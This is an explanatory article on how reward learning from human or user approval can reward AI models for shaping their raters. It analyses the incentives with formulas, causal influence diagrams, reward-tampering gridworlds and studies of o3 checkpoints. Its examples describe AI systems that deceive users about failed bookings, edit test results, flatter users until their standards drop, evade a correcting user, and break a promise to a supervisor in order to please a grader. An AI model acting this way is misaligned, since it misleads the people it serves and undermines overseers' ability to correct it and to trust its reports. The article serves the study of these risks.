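# Why training on human approval creates incentives to shape the approver

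## What is training on human approval, and what would it mean to shape the approver?

Training on human approval is a family of methods for adjusting an AI model so that people rate its outputs more highly. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People judge the model's outputs, and a training algorithm then makes the kinds they liked more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was used to train ChatGPT in 2022 and many leading chatbots since.

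The approver is whoever supplies the judgements: a paid annotator, an ordinary user, or another AI model standing in for a person. Developers treat a high rating as evidence of a good output. But a rating depends on what the approver believes, wants and can see, and a model's outputs can affect all three. Better answers raise ratings, but changing the approver might too, and the rating used in training does not distinguish between these causes.

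### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that already answers requests reasonably well, because its developers have trained it on a lot of text and then on examples of good answers. This model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability, usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$, to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe the classic method of training on human approval in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked the model's responses to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields pairs of responses in which the contractor preferred one to the other. These pairs are used to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number predicting how highly people would rate the response.

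To get from "this one is better" to a number, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form. If $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

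Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts a coin flip, a gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

small on average, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. If the chosen response already scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the training step pushes harder. Note what the data leave out. An annotator who picks an answer because it is correct and an annotator who picks it because it sounds sure of itself produce the same training pair.

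The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them in the OpenAI work), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

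The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The policy that maximises the whole expression gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and the flattering one scores one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy is about 7 times as likely to give the flattering answer as the frank one, and with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times as likely. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy shifts toward high-scoring responses, but it works the same way whether a response earns its score through accuracy or charm.

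The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. They also noted that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model from them. In a single cycle, the ratings are collected before reinforcement learning begins, so the policy can't change them during that stage. When the cycle repeats, the policy can influence later ratings, because the people who supply them have been reading the output of the previous round of training.

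### Asking the users instead

Paid annotators are expensive, and their taste may not match that of customers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages of training on users' feedback instead: it is free, satisfied users are good for business, and a model could adapt to each person's needs. But users rarely compare two answers side by side. If they give feedback at all, they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which the pairwise formula can't use. Other algorithms can, including Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses labeled good or bad. The developer deploys the model, collects conversations and ratings, trains on them, and repeats the process with the new model.

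Companies train models on user approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to the chatbot model GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside several others. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns live user interactions into reward signals and produces a new version of its model every five hours.

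The change of approver from annotator to user matters more than the change of algorithm. An annotator typically works from written instructions and has no personal stake in the answer, while a user may be asking about their own marriage or code. The user may also come back later with opinions that the earlier conversation helped to form.

By 2026, human approval is one of several training signals. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is right. AI models also do much of the rating. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. He also describes training in which a model grades each response against a written rubric. Human comparisons still matter for style and other qualities that are hard to check, and companies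 guard this data as a competitive advantage, though the exact mix of signals used to train the newest models is not public. A model that grades responses is also an approver, and a persuasive wrong answer can fool it even if reading that answer doesn't change its weights.

### Three quantities that come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things. The first is the *intended reward*, which is what the designers want maximised, such as the correctness of a program. The second is what people actually approve, given the time and attention they have. The third is the *observed reward*, which is the score the model receives in training and is usually an easily obtained proxy for people's approval.

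In their programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average. In a pilot study, the people judging the programs wrote only about 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers built a training reward that used only the two easiest tests. This reward correlated better with the human verdicts than the full set of tests did (0.59 against 0.49), so imitating human approval closely also meant missing errors that people miss.

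A policy can exploit the gap between the proxy and what people approve, or the gap between what people approve and what the designers intended. Lambert's example of gaming the metric, repeating rare words that happen to raise a reward model's score, exploits the first gap. Anyone who reads the output can see that it is rubbish and throw it out. Exploits of the second gap can't be caught this way, because the person who would catch the problem is the one who missed it. Training directly on thumbs-up ratings narrows the first gap, because the rating is the person's approval, but it doesn't narrow the second.

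### Four routes to approval that a model has not earned

The most direct way to shape the approver is to change what they believe about the output. Williams and colleagues use the example of a booking assistant whose software returns an error that the user cannot see. If the assistant reports that the flight is booked, the user leaves satisfied and may well click thumbs-up. The user's standards are fine, and the user would have clicked thumbs-down if they had known about the error.

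The approver's standards can change too. Someone who shows an assistant a draft essay every evening and always gets warm praise may, after a few months, find an ordinary editor's comments hostile and mark down any answer that contains them. The ratings are sincere, but they reflect a taste that the assistant helped to create. Paid raters may not be immune to this general kind of drift either. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences as an open question.

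Approvers see and rate only a fraction of what a model does, so a model can skew the data without changing anyone's opinions. An assistant that asks "Was this helpful?" after easy successes but not after a botched repair will get excellent ratings, even if everyone answers honestly.

An AI can also change the recorded score without changing the approver's judgement. A coding agent with permission to edit the file that holds its test results could write "passed" in it, just as a student could alter a teacher's grade book without changing the teacher's opinion of the essay. This is possible even when a program has replaced the human judge.

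Researchers use overlapping names for these. Williams and colleagues use *feedback gaming* to mean getting positive feedback by harmful means such as flattery or deception. *Feedback tampering* means improperly influencing the feedback from which the reward is learned. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between exploiting a loophole in a badly specified objective and interfering with the feedback channel, which a capable system might do even if the objective were correct.

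A model can often gain unearned approval without changing the approver. Annotators are known to favor long answers, for example. If a model raises its scores by becoming wordier, it has exploited a bias that existed before training and remains the same afterwards. To test whether a model has changed its approvers, one could have people rate the same set of responses, none of them from the model, before and after months of using it, alongside a comparison group who did not use it. If the model had changed its users, their ratings would shift in a way that the comparison group's did not.

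Real cases often mix the two. The false booking message changes the user's belief about one flight, but it relies on the user's existing trust in confident statements. Flattery exploits people's existing desire for praise and may also make them more sure of themselves, which changes how they rate the next answer. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, because researchers can more easily measure and correct for a bias that doesn't change while they study it.

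### Incentive, intent and capability

Training can create an incentive to shape the approver even if the model doesn't want to manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says there is an incentive for a behaviour if it increases the reward the system receives during training. An *influence incentive* exists when the policies that score best change the approver, compared with leaving the approver alone. Whether one exists depends on the whole training setup, including the data and who does the rating. Researchers can sometimes rule it out using a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what. Similarly, a salesman on commission has an incentive to oversell even if he never does, and anyone can see this from his contract.

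To say that a system intends to manipulate is to make a further claim about what happens inside it. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" only for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour affects some objective. An incentive can affect behaviour without intent. If deceptive booking messages happen to earn more thumbs-up, training makes them more common, even if the system never plans to deceive. A model may also manipulate without any incentive from the reward, because it has imitated manipulative text from the internet.

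The incentive to shape the approver depends partly on how much influence the system could have, since a system that barely affects people has little to gain from trying. Even when influence would be rewarded, training may never produce a policy that exerts it, either because there is too little data or because the policy settles on another strategy first. Harmless behavior from a model is therefore weak evidence that its training setup is harmless.

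### How far ahead the reward counts

Whether it pays to change someone also depends on how far ahead training looks. In reinforcement learning an *episode* is one complete run of the task, from a starting situation to an end. If it has $T$ steps with rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$, the standard aim is to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps of reward that count when training credits an action. *Myopic training* cuts this to the minimum and credits each action only with its immediate reward.

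Suppose an assistant talks to the same user twice, and the user scores each conversation. Frank answers score 0.7 both times. Flattery scores only 0.6 the first time, because it gets in the way of the task, but it makes the user a more lenient judge, who gives 0.9 the second time. Myopic training counts only the immediate score, so it favours frankness, by 0.7 to 0.6. If training counts both conversations in full, it favours flattery, by 1.5 to 1.4. More generally, if the second score is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, training favours flattery when $\gamma > 0.5$.

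Standard RLHF has a short horizon. Each episode is one prompt and one response, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model said. (Implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$, but with episodes this short, that only means all the words of a response share one score.) The model therefore gets no credit for influencing a judge in ways that would raise later scores. It does get full credit for the lie about the flight, which raises the score of the current response. Some developers have reasons to use a longer horizon. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written after the April 2025 update turned out noticeably flattering, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That could well penalize answers that please users today and disappoint them next week. But if next month's satisfaction counts towards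 the reward for today's answer, training can also reward the model for changing the user during that month.

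## When does maximising a rating reward changing the rater?

Suppose an assistant talks to the same user ten times and gets a score between 0 and 1 after each conversation. Honest help scores 0.6 every time, for a total of 6.0. The assistant could instead spend the first conversation lowering the user's standards, perhaps by arguing that careful answers are pedantic. The user dislikes that conversation and gives it 0.2, but then gives 0.9 to each of the next nine, for a total of 8.3. Training favours honesty, by 0.6 to 0.2, if it credits each answer only with its immediate score, but it favours lowering the user's standards if it credits all ten scores.

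The switch comes well before ten. Lowering the standards costs 0.4 once and gains 0.3 in every later conversation, so it already wins over three conversations, by 2.0 to 1.8. More generally, suppose that changing the rater costs $c$ now and adds $g$ to each later score, and that training counts $n$ scores with a discount factor $\gamma$. Changing the rater pays when

$$g\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) > c.$$

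With the invented numbers and ten conversations, that happens once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.57. If only one score counts, the left side is zero, so no sacrifice made to change the rater can be worthwhile.

### Causal influence diagrams

Nobody has numbers like these for a real user, but causal influence diagrams sometimes let researchers do without them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines such a diagram as a graph of arrows without loops. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities it maximises, and chance nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one thing may causally affect another, while an arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses. A full model adds a probability distribution for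 every node except the decisions, whose distributions come from the policy. The best policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

The first two conversations of the example give this graph, where $A$ is an answer, $R$ a rating and $J_2$ the standards by which the user judges the second conversation:

$$A_1 \to R_1, \qquad A_1 \to J_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_2 \to R_2.$$

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use such graphs to look for instrumental goals. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Causes run along the arrows, so influencing $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The user's later standards, $J_2$, lie on the path $A_1 \to J_2 \to R_2$. Under myopic training,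 however, $R_1$ is the only reward that counts for $A_1$, and no path from $A_1$ to $R_1$ goes through $J_2$. Myopic training therefore removes the incentive to change the user's later standards, whatever numerical values the model uses.

A second rule covers nodes that affect reward only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent's only reason to influence such a node is to get better information from it. For example, an assistant that asks a clear question changes what the user tells it. If the user's reply affects the rating only through the assistant's next answer, the assistant gains nothing by distorting that reply.

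A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but it can't prove that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* depend on another. Suppose lowering the user's standards raised later scores from 0.6 to just 0.64. Nine conversations would then recover only 0.36 of the 0.4 lost, so honesty would still score higher over all ten, even though the diagram would be the same. A path means that some choice of probabilities would create an incentive, and someone still has to find out whether the real probabilities do.

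The proof that the incentive is absent also depends on which arrows the graph leaves out. Omitting the arrow from $A_1$ to $J_2$ assumes that the assistant can't affect the user's standards. Carroll and colleagues point out that even the choice of nodes is often ambiguous, because there may be no clear boundary between a person's preferences, their beliefs and the AI system itself. For example, a user's growing trust in the assistant could be part of $J_2$ or a separate node. An analyst who leaves it out altogether will miss any path that runs through it.

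### Two kinds of reward tampering

Textbook reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given. Everitt and colleagues instead give it parameters, written $\Theta^R$, that settle how much reward each state of the world earns, and they let the parameters change over time. With $S_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$, the observed and intended rewards are

$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_*).$$

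The starred parameters are the ones the designers intend, and the unstarred ones are those currently in force. The next values of the unstarred parameters depend, possibly with some randomness, on their current values, the intended values, the state of the world and the agent's actions. Designers want the parameters to be changeable so that a user can correct them, but the agent's actions may then change them too, which creates the problematic path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$.

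The designers expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one eventually, provided certain conditions hold. These conditions typically require the agent not to interfere with the reward function's code or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. It could rewrite the code, or it could tamper with the feedback, for example by writing its own update when it normally receives wireless updates from its manufacturer.

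Tampering with the *inputs* corrupts the information that reaches the reward function but leaves the function itself unchanged. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

With a human rater, the distinction is roughly between changing how someone judges and changing what they see. The assistant that wears down a user's standards changes how the user judges, while the booking assistant that hides a failed booking changes what the user sees. A model that exploits a rater's long-standing weakness for wordy answers does neither. Everitt and colleagues count that as gaming a badly specified reward, which their analysis does not cover.

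What counts as tampering depends on the conditions the designers wrote down. If an assistant talks a user out of a mistaken view and the user's ratings change as a result, no one can tell from the mathematics alone whether that was tampering or help. They also have to judge which changes to a person are legitimate.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

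$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\#\,\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\#\,\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The initial settings wrongly reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects them. But the board also has a square for each setting, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and stepping on either flips its setting between −1 and +1. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or step on those two squares.

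| Settings (diamond, rock) | One diamond in goal area | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, faulty (−1, +1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Corrected by the user (+1, −1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After tampering (+1, +1) | +1 | +1 | +2 |

An optimal standard agent, which maximises the sum of its observed rewards, gets both settings to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. This takes one flip of the diamond square from the initial settings. The agent must then avoid the user, who would set rocks back to −1. With one object of each kind in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0 because the rock cancels the diamond. As in the ten conversations, the agent gives up a few steps at the start to get more reward in every later step.

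In the input-tampering version, the agent and its reward function both receive a view of only four squares near the agent. Two special squares let the agent place a fake diamond or a fake rock over part of this view. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most observed reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, so it doesn't need to move the real diamond.

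In the example, the path can also exist without the incentive, because tampering gains nothing if the reward function already gives the maximum in every state. For other cases, Everitt and colleagues design agents whose diagrams lack the path. Their code for the example is part of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts these environments into text so that researchers can run language models through them.

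### Frozen reward models and anonymous annotators

The gridworld agent acts in the same world that holds its reward settings. Everitt and colleagues model only this online case. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training on data collected beforehand, but leave the details to later work.

Classic RLHF seems to avoid the incentive to change the rater, because the ratings have already been collected and the reward model is fixed by the time reinforcement learning starts. In the diagram for this stage, the only path runs from the response to the reward model's score. That path doesn't pass through anyone's beliefs or standards, so this stage can't reward the policy for changing a person.

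Training a policy against a reward model does not reward it for changing any person, but this protects people less than one might hope, because the reward model still favours whatever swayed the annotators. If they preferred confident wrong answers, it scores such answers highly, and the policy learns to write them with no annotator present. These answers can still change the people who read them after release.

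Even when developers repeat the cycle, a model gets no credit for influencing the next cycle's ratings so long as each round of training counts only the scores from its own reward model. Users may still change, and those changes may affect the next reward model, but only as a side effect. But developers can reintroduce that credit through their own choices. If a company runs several versions for months and keeps the one whose users end up giving the highest ratings, it is selecting for versions that made their users easier to please, even if training itself rewards only individual answers.

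Keeping annotators anonymous to the model helps against slow influence. If a different person scores each of the ten conversations, an assistant that lowers the first user's standards gets 0.2 and then nine ordinary scores of 0.6. Its total of 5.6 is again lower than an honest assistant's. But training can still reward a trick that works on people in general, even if the model knows nothing about them individually. Users chatting with the model are also much less anonymous than annotators, because their opinions are often in the prompt and the assistant may well talk to them again.

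Models can reason about a grader, and tailor their work to it, without knowing who or what it is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report on two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On tests aimed at this behaviour, the checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. In one hand-picked example, a model added irrelevant string-parsing to its code because a hidden file in its workspace checked for it. These graders were automated and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages don't transfer to released chatbots and human raters.

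### Does reward become the model's goal?

Whether a trained model pursues reward is a separate question from what its training rewards. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it mostly won't. His essay deals with model-free policy-gradient methods, which classic RLHF uses. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Because the robot is dealing with trash and cans when the reward arrives, the reward strengthens its habits about them. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward, but its training hasn't taught it to act in order to get the button pressed.

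Turner agrees that training selects for high reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with high reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who optimise for it. Turner also dismisses the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy in the long run, because their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every available action would soon destroy itself.

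He seems right that reward doesn't become a model's goal by definition. But an incentive to influence raters can exist without that, because training makes flattery more common whenever flattery scores better. The objection does weaken the prediction that a model will find ways of influencing its raters that it never tried in training. For example, a policy-gradient agent in the gridworld that never stepped on the diamond-setting square would get no reinforcement for stepping on it, however much reward that would bring.

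Turner considers an agent that hits the reward button by accident while exploring, and so learns to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it would do. This is hard to do when the reward comes from a person, because every answer goes to the human who rates it. A language model has also read a great deal of flattery before the ratings begin. It has read about rewards and graders too, so it can already think about pleasing a grader, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would affect his argument.

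*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a different kind of agent, an idealised planner that must learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose its designers send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this, because all its evidence about their satisfaction arrives as reward. It therefore has an incentive to take control of the reward.

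The same problem arises with ratings. Reward might come from satisfied users or from clicks on the thumbs-up button. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as only satisfied users click. If the agent then nags an unhappy user into clicking and still receives the reward, only the click hypothesis is consistent with the result.

The argument needs six assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does, and it must judge sensibly what is worth learning. It must not start out with a strong bias against the hypothesis that the goal is the signal itself rather than what the signal represents. It must lose little by running experiments to tell the two hypotheses apart. The argument also assumes that taking control of the reward is probably possible if no theoretical argument rules it out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat the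 people who try to stop it.

A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't fit this description if it receives no reward signal after release, because it then has no reward to experiment with. An agent with a short horizon would also give up a lot by experimenting compared with anything it could gain. An agent that keeps learning from ratings through a long project would fit the description much better.

Cohen and colleagues also assume an agent that plans to get what the reward indicates, but Turner disputes whether training produces such agents. His robot could understand the button perfectly and still prefer to deal with the trash. His position is weakest for tasks in which the agent has to discover what scores points as it goes, such as an unfamiliar game without instructions. To do well, the agent must guess what raises the score and then do it, and a model trained on many such tasks gets a lot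 of practice at this.

The best evidence about real models comes from a further experiment by Højmark and colleagues. A model that cares about its designers' wishes and one that cares about its grader behave identically when the designers and the grader want the same thing, so the researchers made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of fabricated documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers used training because a capable model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but later needed the tool to finish its work.

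A late checkpoint of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers also ran neutral tests of coding style, such as whether the model wrote loops or a more compact equivalent. Over training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. A general increase in deference to authority is therefore an unlikely explanation.

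The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about grading, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reward leaves only habits about the task. But the experiment measured whether the model would satisfy the grader, and a model can do that without trying to change the grader's standards. We also can't tell from the result why the model sided with the grader, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

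In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3's reasoning at the end of the same kind of training writes that "we can't tell what it is", disagreeing with colleagues who saw a model that only sought reward on the current episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that are about as plausible. The difference could matter a good deal for the rater. A model that cares only about its score on the current task has a reason to mislead today's rater, but no reason to spend effort influencing next month's. A model that cares about how future training will treat it has a reason to do both, even if the training algorithm never rewarded it for a later rating.

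## Whose preferences count if the AI can change them?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Doing what Alice wants could now mean following either request, and it isn't obvious which is right. Suppose also that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely pleased with her assistant, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

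The example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Most alignment methods assume that a person has fixed preferences for the system to learn and satisfy. If preferences change, somebody has to choose between the earlier and the later ones. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if the system can cause the change, satisfying the preferences that people's behaviour reveals "shapes people rather than serving them".

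### A decision process with a changing judge

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world, and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible cognitive state of the person, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so one action can change both. $R_\theta$ is the reward function of a person in state $\theta$. It can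 score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state, just as a sober person can have firm opinions about how friends should treat them when they are drunk.

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the person's reward function if

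$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. There is an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy influences the person. This test is broader than the one based on causal influence diagrams, because it includes side effects. If the best-scoring coding assistant happens to make programmers careless, that counts, even if their carelessness earns the assistant nothing. The definition also needs a sensible meaning for "doing nothing", which is hard to supply for a news feed that has to show something.

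### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Expose Bob to conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
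| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer, while the believer wants the system always to show it, even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this case *normatively ambiguous* because no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

Now suppose that Bob scores each step as he is at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so constant exposure earns $100H - 200$ over $H$ steps, while doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three, exposure wins by 100 to 30. Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. (A theorem in the paper extends the point to a wider class of cases with long horizons.)

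One could argue that the system should convert Bob because, if the scores are right, his life contains more satisfaction as a conspiracy theorist. This argument assumes that scores can be added up over time and that both Bobs use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues show how badly the second assumption can fail. Imagine someone who prefers being left alone to being influenced, by 5 to 0 before the influence and by 25 to 20 afterwards. The preference is the same, but the influenced version gives both options higher scores. Over two steps, influencing this person and then leaving them alone scores 0 + 25, while leaving them alone throughout scores only 5 + 5. Maximising the total therefore means influencing someone who, both before and after, prefers to be left alone.

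Having natural Bob give conversion a much lower score to reflect his objection wouldn't help, because the other Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and so on without end.

Someone familiar with reinforcement learning might prefer to include Bob's opinions in the state of the world and define a single reward function over that whole state. This makes the mathematics standard, but the designer must still decide whose opinion to use when scoring a step that changes Bob.

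The numbers can't settle it either. Carroll and colleagues use exactly the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores this −100, but energised Diana scores it +100 and wants the nudges to continue even when she is tired. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the scores and the transitions must treat the two cases alike, so in these people's view it will get at least one of them wrong.

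### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The third column shows what each recommends for Bob if he starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | What it rewards | Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person judges it at that moment | Expose | Pays for moving people into states that give higher scores |
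| Final reward | Every step, as the person judges it at the end | Expose | Ignores the person's earlier views, so almost any successful persuasion pays |
| Initial reward | Every step, as the person would have judged it at the start | Do nothing | Can lock people into old views, and can still push them to change |
| Natural-shifts reward | Every step, judged by the views the person would probably have held by then without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course, and can still favour harmful influence |
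| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's natural development unchanged | Do nothing | Rules out helpful influence too, and may leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, as the person judges it now | Do nothing | Limits what the system can do, and tricks that work at once, such as clickbait, still pay |
| Privileged reward | Every step, judged by one view that the designers consider correct | Depends on the view chosen | Somebody must choose the view, and satisfying it may still change the person for the worse |
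| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, with no further gain available to one version without a loss to another | Do nothing | A single dissenting version can veto a policy |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as one step. An annotator begins every response in roughly the same frame of mind, but judges all of it after reading it. If the response flattered them or hid a mistake behind an authoritative tone, they score it while flattered or misled. A short horizon doesn't prevent this. Even over a single step, final reward gives 100 for exposing Bob and 10 for leaving him alone, because Bob scores each action with the preferences he has after it.

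The researchers admit that modelling every token as changing the reader's preferences is a stretch. It seems less of a stretch if $\theta$ includes beliefs, which a few sentences can easily change. If a whole response counts as a single step, the same training looks like myopic reward, and they list RLHF under both. If users rated every reply and training maximised the total over the conversation, it would resemble real-time reward. If users gave one rating at the end of the conversation, it would resemble final reward.

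Initial reward, like a frozen reward model, gives no credit for winning anyone over, but it can hold people to preferences they would otherwise have left behind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Suppose developers first ask Bob what he wants when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The best policy then keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to his natural state, it draws him in again, whatever he now says. Asking Bob again every few months may not free him, because while he is kept in that state he will ask to stay there. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie wanted at the outset. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

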